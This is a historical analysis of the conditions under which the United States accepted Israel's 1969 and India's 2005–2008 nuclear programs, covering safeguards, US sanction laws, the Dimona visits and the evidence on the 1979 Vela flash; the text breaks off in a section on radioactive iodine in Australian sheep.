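# Conditions attached to accepting Israel's and India's nuclear programs, and how well they were kept

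## The two bargains and how to judge a condition

Israel and India both built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of such weapons. The United States opposed both programs for years, but came to tolerate Israel's after 1969 and India's after 2005. Such a decision is an accommodation, in which a great power tolerates another state's nuclear program that it used to oppose, usually on conditions. Israel promised to keep its weapons out of sight. India promised, among other things, to open part of its nuclear industry to inspectors and to continue refraining from tests. The value of those promises depends on their exact terms and on what would have happened if either country had broken them.

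### What the treaty asks, and of whom

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other country is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even if it has nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974 and Israel has never acknowledged exploding one, so both are non-nuclear-weapon states and could join the treaty only by giving up their weapons.

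Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate toward disarmament. The five also promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. Accommodation bothers people who care about the treaty because it lets a country stay outside, keep its weapons and still get the technology that members were offered for forgoing them.

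Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their coverage depends on the agreement a country has signed. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in 2023, which give the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the material, buildings and equipment they name.

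The difference is easy to miss in the IAEA's yearly findings. For 2024 the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For India, Israel and Pakistan it could vouch only for items "to which safeguards had been applied". That narrower finding can be true even if a country is making bomb material at a facility without safeguards.

Comprehensive agreements also have a weakness, because inspectors start from what a government chooses to declare. The usual remedy is an Additional Protocol, which adds reporting duties and gives inspectors wider access. All 75 of those states had one. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) describes the two agreements together as the current standard of verification under the NPT, and India and Israel fall far short of it.

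It may seem odd to worry about whether an ordinary power station is on an inspector's list. The reason is plutonium. As a uranium-fueled reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, and a chemical plant can later separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), virtually any mix of plutonium isotopes can go into a nuclear weapon, though some mixes are less convenient and less efficient than others. So a reactor that lights a city can also supply an arsenal, and when a government sorts its reactors into civilian and military ones it is making a military decision. (The other route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. It too has civilian and military uses.)

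### The 1974 test and the rules that followed it

In May 1974 India showed how little separated civilian from military nuclear technology when it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, which used American heavy water, a liquid that some reactors need to run on natural uranium. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a record of Kissinger, then Secretary of State, admitting to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

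Washington responded by bringing the suppliers together. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In the fall of 1975 they agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to require safeguards on a list of other items. France, which had refused to sign the NPT and feared being outvoted, joined after Kissinger assured it that the group would act only by consensus. The guidelines were also voluntary, and each government applied them for itself. The consensus rule and the voluntary guidelines have both lasted, and they matter for India because they make it hard for the group to punish anyone.

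The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early guidelines did not require a buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. France opposed such a requirement, and disagreement over it was one reason the group stopped meeting after 1978. Members returned to the issue after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear program, and from 1992 they required non-nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards on all their nuclear material before they could buy. This rule shut India and Israel out of most nuclear trade.

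In 1976 Congress passed the Symington amendment, which cuts off most economic and military aid to countries that trade in enrichment technology outside safeguards. The current version, *Nuclear enrichment transfers* in the U.S. Code, allows the President to continue aid only by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not develop nuclear weapons.

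The Glenn amendment of 1977 covers both nuclear explosions and trade in reprocessing technology. The U.S. Code section *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices* lists the current penalties for a non-nuclear-weapon state that detonates a nuclear device. The United States must end aid, except food and humanitarian help, along with arms sales, military financing and government credit. American banks may not lend to the country's government, except to finance purchases of food and farm goods, and the United States must oppose loans to it from international lenders. The President must impose the penalties at once, though he can delay them for up to 30 days of a congressional session. He can generally waive them only if Congress passes a resolution allowing it. The amendment uses the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, including its cut-off date,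 so it applies to both India and Israel.

A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs American nuclear exports. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) explains, two of the Act's provisions were obstacles for India. One requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material if the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The other ends exports to any such state that has exploded a nuclear device since March 1978, and India had tested again in 1998. Under these provisions, no president could sell India a reactor without a new law.

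### Israel, 1969

Israel's bargain came before most of these rules existed. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified American papers, senior officials spent the first months of the Nixon administration arguing over whether to try to stop an Israeli bomb they thought was nearly ready. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird wanted to try. Nixon let his officials question the Israeli ambassador in July 1969 but would not let them hold back Phantom fighter jets, the only leverage that might have worked. American officials stopped pressing Israel after Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir on September 26.

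No written record of that conversation is available. Historians have pieced together the terms of this 1969 understanding from later papers and from how both governments behaved. *The Obama-Netanyahu Meeting* (Cohen and Perkovich, 2009) gives the version that most specialists accept. Meir told Nixon that Israel already had the bomb and pledged to keep it untested, undeclared and out of politics. Nixon agreed to end the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona and to stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. In February 1970 Israel's ambassador told Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign.

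### India, 2005 to 2008

India's bargain took more than three years, and each step was documented. On July 18, 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in a joint statement that Bush would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India and ask Congress to change the law. In March 2006 the two governments agreed on which Indian facilities would count as civilian. In December 2006 Bush signed the Hyde Act, in which Congress let the President waive the Atomic Energy Act's obstacles to cooperation on certain conditions. The text of the cooperation agreement, known as the 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, was ready in July 2007.

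The deal then stalled because Singh's government depended on the votes of left-wing parties that opposed it. They withdrew their support in July 2008, and he narrowly survived a confidence vote. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on August 1, and in September the NSG exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. The U.S. House approved the 123 agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. The agreement entered into force on December 6, 2008.

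| | Israel, 1969 | India, 2005–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Secret and unwritten, between two leaders | Public and written, with votes in Congress and decisions by the IAEA's board and the NSG |
| What the country promised | No test, no declaration, low visibility | Safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors by 2014; an Additional Protocol; a continued moratorium on tests; stricter export controls; support for curbs on enrichment and reprocessing technology and for a treaty to end production of bomb material |
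| What the United States gave | An end to the Dimona visits and to pressure over the NPT | A waiver from its own export law, and a campaign to win the same from the NSG |
| What the country kept | Its weapons, with no known limit on their number | Its weapons, plus eight power reactors and its enrichment plants outside safeguards |

The NSG's decision also allowed its other members to sell to India, and France and Russia had both signed nuclear agreements with India before the American one took effect. India told the United States in writing that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactor capacity. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of mid-2012, American companies had not begun any nuclear trade with India, largely because Indian law could make a reactor's supplier pay for an accident.

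### Four questions

The answers to four questions largely show whether a promise in a deal like these is valuable or almost worthless.

**Was the promise defined?** The Glenn amendment's wording, "detonates a nuclear explosive device", is about as clear as a condition can be. A promise to support a future treaty is much vaguer, since almost anything short of open opposition could count as support.

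One test of a condition is whether outsiders could detect a breach. Seismometers around the world would register a large underground nuclear explosion, but not the assembly of a warhead in a closed workshop. Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors have a fair chance of noticing that plutonium is missing from a listed reactor, but they have no right to inspect an unlisted one.

**Who decided whether a condition had been broken?** Under the Glenn amendment, the President decides and may not delegate the decision, and no penalty starts until he has made it. A president who doesn't want to find a breach can therefore delay by asking for better evidence. Congress once tried to make doubt a reason to stop aid instead. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway 2000) describes the Pressler amendment of 1985, which stopped most aid to Pakistan unless the President certified every year that Pakistan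 had no nuclear device. In October 1990 the first President Bush could not certify that, and the aid stopped. In the NSG, members can impose a collective cut-off only by consensus, so a single member can block it.

**Was the penalty credible?** A country that punishes another usually loses something too, perhaps an ally or a customer. The American record gives reason to doubt such threats. President Carter found Pakistan in breach of the Symington amendment in 1979, yet Pakistan received American aid from 1982 to 1990 under presidential waivers. When India tested in May 1998, President Clinton imposed the Glenn penalties within two days, and he imposed them on Pakistan at the end of the month. But before the end of the year Congress gave him the power to waive many of them for one year, and in 1999, as Hathaway notes, it made that power indefinite and extended it to the remaining penalties.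 The threat failed to deter India, which tested after the law had been in force for two decades, and any government considering a test since then has known how soon Congress allowed waivers.

Good answers to all four questions would still leave open whether the condition did any good, because a promise can be kept to the letter without achieving its purpose. In an invented example, a town lets a tannery keep working beside its river on condition that no waste leaves by the outflow pipe. The promise is clear, and a chemist samples the water at the pipe every week. The tannery blocks the pipe and tips its waste into a pit behind the works, from which it seeps into the river and kills the fish. The chemist correctly reports that there is no waste at the pipe. If the chemist had ever found any there, the mayor would have had to rule on it, and the only penalty in the contract was to close the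 tannery, which employs a third of the town.

Whether a bargain succeeded depends on what the side that set the condition wanted from it. An American government that wanted Israel to have no bomb gained very little from Israel's promise to keep the bomb out of sight, but one that feared an open arms race in the Middle East may have gained a lot. Cohen and Perkovich lean toward the second view. They argue that forcing Israel into the open, without a wider regional peace, would push Egypt and other neighbors to seek a nuclear status of their own.

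## The 1969 understanding and the end of American visits to Dimona

From 1965, Israel promised Washington that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but nobody had settled what "introduce" meant. The question became urgent in the fall of 1968, when Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets and officials at the State Department and the Pentagon saw a chance to get something in return.

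### What "introduce" meant

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated for the United States with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington and a future prime minister. In an early list of demands, drawn up in October, Warnke proposed that Israel acquire no nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, open specified sites to inspection twice a year, and sign and ratify the NPT.

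On November 5 Warnke handed Rabin a draft along these lines. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day records Rabin asking whether Israel would be refused the Phantoms unless it accepted the conditions. Warnke said he would recommend that. Rabin brought his government's answer on November 8. According to that day's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that Israel had come to buy aircraft and not to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel". He particularly disliked the demand for inspections. Americans already went to Israel's reactor at Dimona, but as guests, and Israel had always avoided the word "inspect". Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. Rabin replied that the two countries already had an agreement on visits. The note-taker recorded nervous laughter from the Israelis when Warnke pointed out that it covered only Dimona and not the sites where Israel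 was making missiles.

Israeli representatives then bypassed Warnke and appealed to the White House, and within days the Secretary of Defense told him to drop the draft, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*. Warnke tried instead to clarify the promise Israel had already made. On November 12, Rabin argued to him that a country introduced a nuclear weapon only when it had tested the weapon and made its existence public. Warnke answered that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. He came away convinced that Israel already had untested bombs.

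The two governments concluded the sale in an exchange of letters. In his letter, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1968), Warnke stated the American position that "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms would count as introducing them. He also confirmed that Washington could cancel the sale before delivery if Israel went back on its assurances. But Israel never accepted his definition. Rabin telephoned to make sure that the letter did not suggest otherwise, and Warnke agreed to change its last sentence. The two governments therefore signed a deal without agreeing on what its main condition meant. Under Rabin's reading, Israel could stockpile finished bombs, although even one would break its promise as Warnke defined it.

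### What the visitors could see

The United States had one direct way to check on Israel, which was to visit Dimona, where Israel had secretly begun building in 1958. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had arranged roughly yearly visits to assure themselves that Israel was not making weapons there. The visits partly reassured the State Department, which called itself "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" in a briefing paper for a January 1968 summit that Israel had not started a program to produce a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, some CIA officials had believed since 1966 that Israel had a full weapons capability but had not told the State Department.

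Israel showed the American visitors the reactor but kept them away from the underground plant that separated plutonium from its spent fuel. It reportedly walled up the elevators that led down to the plant and set up a false control room. The plant became public knowledge in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described it to a British newspaper.

The last visit took place in July 1969. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the team's reports, the Israelis restricted the visit so much that the Americans could not fully examine the site. The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit but did not get one. Members of the team partly blamed Washington, which they believed would not support a real inspection in which they felt free to ask directly relevant questions. The arrangement was much weaker than IAEA safeguards,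 since Israel decided what the Americans would see and Washington did not want a quarrel.

### The review of 1969

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks after Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program*, trace the new administration's policy review in part to a long memorandum he sent in February to the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird. Warnke wanted the administration to put heavy pressure on Israel, starting with the President himself. Laird took up the cause, and on April 11 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a study of the options, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). Kissinger restricted it to a handful of officials, excluding the government's arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff conducted the Dimona visits.

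The study is now public, in the same declassified file as *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a memorandum to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson. The departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of making bombs, but disagreed about how to achieve this. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion. It argued that cutting off conventional arms might drive Israel faster toward the bomb, and that Israel would doubt any threat of a cutoff, because no administration could easily deny it weapons while Arab commandos were attacking it.

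The Pentagon replied that years of persuasion had achieved nothing. It argued that Washington could withhold aircraft for a while without endangering Israel, whose military superiority over its neighbors was complete and would last at least another year. Other suppliers had proved unreliable, and Israel now depended heavily on American arms. The Pentagon put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent, though this looks more like a guess than a calculation.

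By the summer, even the officials who favored pressure were willing to accept less. David Packard, Laird's deputy, told a meeting on June 26 that the United States could tolerate secret weapons research if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons. A July plan for talks with Rabin went further in a footnote. The Americans would ask Israel to promise not to possess nuclear explosives, but would privately tolerate any work short of a fully assembled device. An earlier State Department proposal had put off defining that limit and deciding how to verify it until later talks with Israel.

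The remaining question was whether to use the Phantom jets as leverage. The first were due in September, and Israel had asked to receive them in August. On July 14 Packard warned Laird that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy" with it. Two days later Kissinger told Richardson that Nixon was "leery" of using the aircraft as leverage. This was consistent with Nixon's order in February forbidding his officials to plan any pressure on other countries to join the NPT.

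### Three questions and a private meeting

Richardson and Packard saw Rabin on July 29 with a stern statement and nothing behind it. They asked him for three things:

- a report on Israel's study of whether to sign the NPT
- an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess"
- an assurance that Israel would not produce or deploy its Jericho missile.

Rabin gave no answers, but he remarked that the Dimona visits gave Washington a close look at what Israel was doing. Richardson told him that the visits did not remove American concern. When Richardson raised the matter again on August 28, Rabin said it was a difficult subject a month before an election. Richardson replied that the meaning of a word did not seem to depend on an election. According to Richardson, the ambassador would say only that there were no secrets in Israel's democratic system.

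In September the State Department sent Nixon an assessment, cleared by the CIA and other agencies, that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". The department still advised him to ask Meir to promise that Israel would not possess one.

Nixon and Meir met alone on September 26. Burr and Cohen believe that neither country's national archives holds a record of what Nixon and Meir agreed. Nixon told Barbour that he had dictated an account. When officials who had to carry out the policy asked to see it, Kissinger wrote on their request that he had never seen it.

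With no record of the conversation, the best evidence of the terms is in Kissinger's memoranda to Nixon that fall, quoted in Cohen and Burr's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2006). Kissinger wrote that the President had told Meir his "primary concern" was that Israel make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons and undertake no test program. That is very close to the definition Rabin had offered in November 1968 and Warnke had rejected. But Kissinger had not been in the room, and he apparently knew only part of what had happened. In an October memorandum to Nixon, he was still speculating that Meir might have made some private commitment about the NPT. These papers don't show whether she told Nixon outright that Israel had the bomb or let him understand it.

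### Why Kissinger accepted the answers

Rabin replied to Kissinger in early October that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the NPT after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. On October 15, Rabin gave Richardson a formal version of the reply, which defined "introduction" as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country".

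| | Warnke's draft, November 1968 | Richardson's requests, July 1969 | Result by 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Israel would not develop, make or acquire them | "Not introduce" would mean "not possess" | Israel would not become a "nuclear weapon country" |
| Strategic missiles | Israel would not make, acquire, test or deploy them | Israel would not produce or deploy the Jericho | No operational deployment for at least three years |
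| NPT | Israel would sign and ratify it | Israel would report on its study of the treaty, with a plea to sign | Israel refused to sign |
| Access | Americans would inspect missile and nuclear sites | Nothing beyond the existing Dimona visits | The Dimona visits ended |

Richardson told Nixon that Israel's reply about nuclear weapons did not directly answer the question, but Kissinger chose to find merit in it. Rabin had said his wording followed the NPT. Kissinger reasoned that if Israel promised to remain a non-nuclear-weapon state, it was privately accepting the treaty's central obligation, which was not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

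The argument is weak. Because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, Israel would not have become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition even if it had built and tested bombs in 1969, so Rabin's promise, read that way, did not restrict Israel at all. Kissinger probably saw this problem, since he had asked Rabin the right question. In November he told Nixon that the formula would help "for the record" and provide a "rationale for standing down". In other words, it would let the White House end the dispute inside the government.

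Kissinger (1969) gave his underlying reasons in an earlier paper, the July *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*. He wrote that America's interest was to prevent Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, but that Washington could not control the Israeli program and might not want to try, and that Israel might already have weapons. The only achievable goal, he argued, was to persuade Israel to keep any weapons secret. He thought a secret arsenal would do little international damage because other countries would react only once they knew about it.

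He most feared Moscow's reaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* reports that he thought public knowledge of the program could lead the Soviet Union to supply stockpiles to Arab states. The NSSM 40 study had described a transfer of nuclear weapons as extremely unlikely. It predicted more conventional arms for the Arabs, strongly worded promises of support and perhaps a threat to retaliate if Israel used its bombs. Even these steps would have put Washington under pressure to arm its own clients.

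Kissinger also listed the objections to a policy of secrecy. It would make the United States complicit, and it would be hard to defend given America's public stand against the spread of nuclear weapons. It would also allow Israel to let the world know indirectly what it had, without breaking any pledge. It is unclear whether Nixon ever read this memorandum. When Kissinger wrote it, he still thought the offer of Phantoms might persuade Israel to promise non-possession and sign the NPT, so secrecy was then his fallback.

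Israel never signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. On February 23, 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign, citing Nixon's conversation with Meir, and asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal. Less than a month earlier, officials in the review group had still been arguing that the United States should push the treaty urgently.

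### Did Israel keep the missile promise?

Of the three promises, only the one about missiles had a date. The Jericho, Israel's version of a French design, had a range of about 300 miles. The Pentagon cared about it because it was likely to miss by about half a mile, which made it a poor way to deliver conventional explosives. Anyone who saw Israel deploy it would therefore assume that it carried nuclear warheads.

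Rabin's formal answer reads more like a forecast than a pledge. He told Richardson that "as a result of the French embargo and other factors" there would be no operational deployment of the missiles for at least three years. Richardson took this as confirmation that Israel intended to deploy them later. Kissinger recommended accepting the answer if Israel agreed to discuss the subject again in 1971, or before any decision to deploy.

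It is uncertain whether Israel kept its word. At the June 1969 meeting, the CIA's representative said that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. By September, Cohen and Burr note, American intelligence had evidence that Israel had finished several launch sites for them. These reports show that Israel was preparing to deploy missiles when Rabin gave his answer, but they don't cover what it did over the next three years. The two sides also did not define deployment, so they could have disagreed about whether missiles kept in a warehouse near a finished launch site were deployed.

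The United States also had some reason for distrust. In September 1968 Israel's deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, had told the Secretary of State that the French missile project was dead and that Israel was not making the missiles itself. The National Security Archive calls both statements at least misleading, though it allows that Allon may have been deceiving himself. The promise did not bind Israel after 1972, so it could only delay the missiles.

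### The end of the visits

After Rabin's refusal in February 1970, the White House decided to end the Dimona visits but did not tell the officials who handled Israel day to day. In June, Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to schedule the next visit. Laird later recalled that Kissinger had kept the department's proposal from reaching the review group because he feared being outvoted.

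The decision to end the visits made sense once Nixon cared mainly that Israel not test or announce its bombs. Washington had arranged the visits to find out whether Israel was making bombs, but a test or an announcement would probably become known without them. The visits might even have made the secret harder to keep, because a team that found evidence of a bomb would have had to write a report.

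### What the understanding never limited

As far as the later papers show, Meir accepted no limit on the number of Israel's weapons or on the plutonium it produced for them. In the mid-1970s a leaked CIA report estimated that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons. JTA reported that Rabin, by then prime minister, told his cabinet around the same time that Israel "is not a nuclear power". For several years the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Federation of American Scientists have estimated the arsenal at about 90 warheads. Israel has not explained the purpose of the construction now under way at Dimona.

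None of this breaks the promises of 1969, which allow Israel to build a second reactor or double its arsenal as long as it does so quietly. The promise not to test came into question after an American satellite detected a flash in 1979, and later presidents reportedly renewed the understanding in letters. Neither development limited the size of the arsenal.

### Could Nixon have got more?

One view is that Nixon gave up verification for very little. His officials had a serious alternative. In March 1969 the Pentagon drafted letters for Nixon and Meir to exchange, in which Israel would sign the NPT, stop acquiring nuclear weapons and strategic missiles, and let Americans visit the relevant sites every three months, in return for a reliable supply of conventional arms. Packard reported in July that Kissinger, Richardson, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all broadly supported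 a plan for pressing Israel. Israel badly wanted the jets and had not yet received them. Nixon overruled his advisers without finding out what threatening to withhold them would have achieved.

The opposing view is that by 1969 the United States could not have obtained anything more from Israel. President Johnson had the same leverage in November 1968 and gave it up within days. Israel probably had bombs already, and as the NSSM 40 study pointed out, no one could force it to destroy its designs or its scientists' knowledge. Inspection might not have helped either. In the paper that accompanied their draft letters, Pentagon officials admitted they had not located a nuclear weapons plant. They thought Israel could make weapons without American sensors or inspectors detecting it.

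On possession, the second view is stronger. A promise from Meir in September 1969 not to have the bomb would probably have been false when she made it, and the record of the Dimona visits gives no reason to think that more of them would have exposed the lie. The arsenal's growth would have been easier to check, because Israel's plutonium came from one reactor at a known site. Inspectors with proper access could have tracked its fuel much more easily than they could have searched a country for finished warheads. The NPT would have brought in such inspectors, but Israel was never likely to sign it. A narrower request, for safeguards on the reactor alone, would have left Israel the bombs it already had while restricting its supply of plutonium for more. Israel might well have refused that too, given how Rabin had reacted to the word "inspect". But none of the three questions put to him in July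 1969 was about how much plutonium Dimona was making, and a year later Americans were no longer visiting the site.

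## Israel's promise not to test and the 1979 flash

Outsiders could check the promise not to test more easily than the other promises historians attribute to Meir. A nuclear explosion sends out light, sound, shock waves and radioactive debris, and some of these travel thousands of miles.

Israel could still develop simple nuclear weapons without breaking its promise. Designers can work out most of a simple fission bomb without a nuclear explosion, for example by firing the conventional explosives around a core of ordinary metal and measuring how evenly they squeeze it. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) cites a 1974 American intelligence estimate that Israel had already stockpiled a few fission weapons, although nobody knew of any Israeli test. Tests matter more for designs with little margin for error, such as very small warheads and hydrogen bombs, so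 a promise not to test mainly limits how sophisticated an arsenal can become.

### What the satellite recorded

Just before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on September 22, 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect violations of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions anywhere but underground. Vela 6911 was about 110,000 kilometers up, and its view covered the southern tip of Africa, part of Antarctica and the oceans between them.

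Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain why a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice. The fireball brightens as it grows, because it has more surface to shine from, and then dims as that surface cools. At this stage the shock front, a shell of hot compressed air, hides the much hotter interior. As the shell cools further it becomes transparent, the light inside escapes, and the brightness rises to a second peak. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the energy. Natural events may match the brightness or the timing of this pattern, but not both.

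The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. On September 22 the light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which suggests a yield of one or two kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before this one. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), later data confirmed that all 41 were nuclear explosions.

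But the second flash produced abnormal readings. Vela 6911 carried two light sensors of different sensitivity, so their readings normally differed in a predictable way. The difference during the first flash matched the pattern from 12 earlier explosions, but the difference during the second did not. The sensors sat about 30 centimeters apart, too close together to affect their view of something on Earth but far enough apart to greatly affect their view of something a few meters away. The mismatch therefore suggested a source close to the satellite.

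### Two panels

The CIA asked three scientists for a quick opinion: Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb; and Stephen Lukasik, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency. By October 10 they had found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but noted that the two sensors agreed less well than usual. Garwin wrote a week later that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He also proposed that "skeptical critical experts" examine whether ordinary events could have combined to imitate one.

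The story became public on October 25. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. The panel included Garwin and three of the skeptics he had suggested: Luis Alvarez, Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Muller. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion". It thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors, though it did not insist on this explanation.

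The panel relied mainly on the mismatch in the second flash. It also pointed to about a hundred unexplained signals, nicknamed the zoo, in the Vela records, and to the lack of convincing corroboration from other sources. Air Force planes had found no fallout, no other satellite had detected the flash, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand had been a false alarm.

Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 conference at which Muller defended this work. He recalled that every member had at first believed the flash was a test, and that doubts grew as they studied the data. He now put the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets", and described the report's milder wording as scientific politeness. Another member had been less sure, telling a journalist soon after the report came out that his odds had moved from four to one in favor of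 an explosion to four to one against.

### Could a meteoroid have done it?

The panel never published a model of its meteoroid collision, so Wright and De Geer tried to construct one. The satellite had 26 faces, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and only a hit on one of the six solar panels next to the sensors could quickly have sent debris into their view. Most debris from a brittle panel flies straight out from its surface, which here would carry it away from the sensors' line of sight. The rest would be a spray of hundreds or thousands of particles, and nothing obvious would make them arrive in two bursts.

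They prefer an explanation from a 1980 Sandia National Laboratories study. The sensors normally canceled background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. Background light therefore appeared in the later part of every recording, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In tests after the event, it sometimes appeared after 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2, early enough to distort the recording of the second flash.

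The satellite was also past its design life. From July 1972 to March 1978 a memory fault erased the second half of every recording, so nobody had a recent, complete recording of a known explosion from both sensors to compare with the 1979 recording. The panel's report did not mention the fault.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody can show that background light actually distorted this recording. Wright and De Geer also overstate how rare such a signal would be among the zoo signals. They calculate that only about one in 5,000 should be this dim and this long. But by their own count, 39 of the 83 zoo signals were dim enough and three were long enough. If the two properties are independent, about one in 60 should have both, so a zoo of that size should contain one or two. Their stronger argument is that no zoo signal had a first flash shaped like that of a confirmed nuclear test.

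### A sound in the Atlantic

About 110 minutes after the flash, three American hydrophones near Ascension Island, in the mid-Atlantic, picked up a strong pulse. Sound can cross an ocean in the layer of water where it travels most slowly, because the water above and below bends it back in. A team of 75 at the Naval Research Laboratory studied the pulse and wrote a 300-page report, which is still classified. In a second paper, De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstruct the findings, mostly from a letter that Alan Berman, the laboratory's research director, sent to the White House in December 1980.

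The laboratory worked out the direction of the sound from its arrival times at the three hydrophones, and the distance from how much the pulse had spread out in time. The sound had traveled about 10,000 kilometers and arrived from the south-southwest. At 1.5 kilometers per second, it must have started within about a minute of the flash. A match this close is partly luck, since a 5 percent error in the distance would shift the start time by more than five minutes.

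The laboratory placed the explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory about 2,200 kilometers southeast of Cape Town. Those islands do not lie south-southwest of Ascension, but De Geer and Wright conclude that the hydrophones picked up an echo from an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands, while underwater mountains weakened the direct sound. That is physically reasonable, but the location then depends on having identified the echo correctly.

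The White House panel and the laboratory described the sound data so differently that they might have been discussing two separate recordings:

| | White House panel | Naval Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the signal | A few decibels above the noise | 25 decibels above the noise, a ratio of about 300 to 1 |
| Frequencies analyzed | A band 1 hertz wide, centered on 16 hertz | 11 to 14 hertz |
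| Similar signals at other times | 176 signals above background in 156 hours | None with the same features in the 30 days before or after |

De Geer and Wright suspect that the panel may have used data from a noisier station in Newfoundland, or the weak direct sound at Ascension instead of the echo. Outsiders can't check this without the laboratory's report.

The water depth in the laboratory's account is also a problem. Berman compared the pulse with French tests at Pacific atolls and inferred an explosion over water 10 to 20 meters deep, but the shelf between the Prince Edward Islands is 50 to 200 meters deep. De Geer and Wright accept that the French comparison may not be entirely apt.

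### Iodine in Australian sheep

Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Sheep that graze on contaminated grass concentrate it in their thyroid glands. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, regularly tested thyroids from a Melbourne slaughterhouse, and in the fall of 1979 he received batches from October 22, November 5 and November 12.

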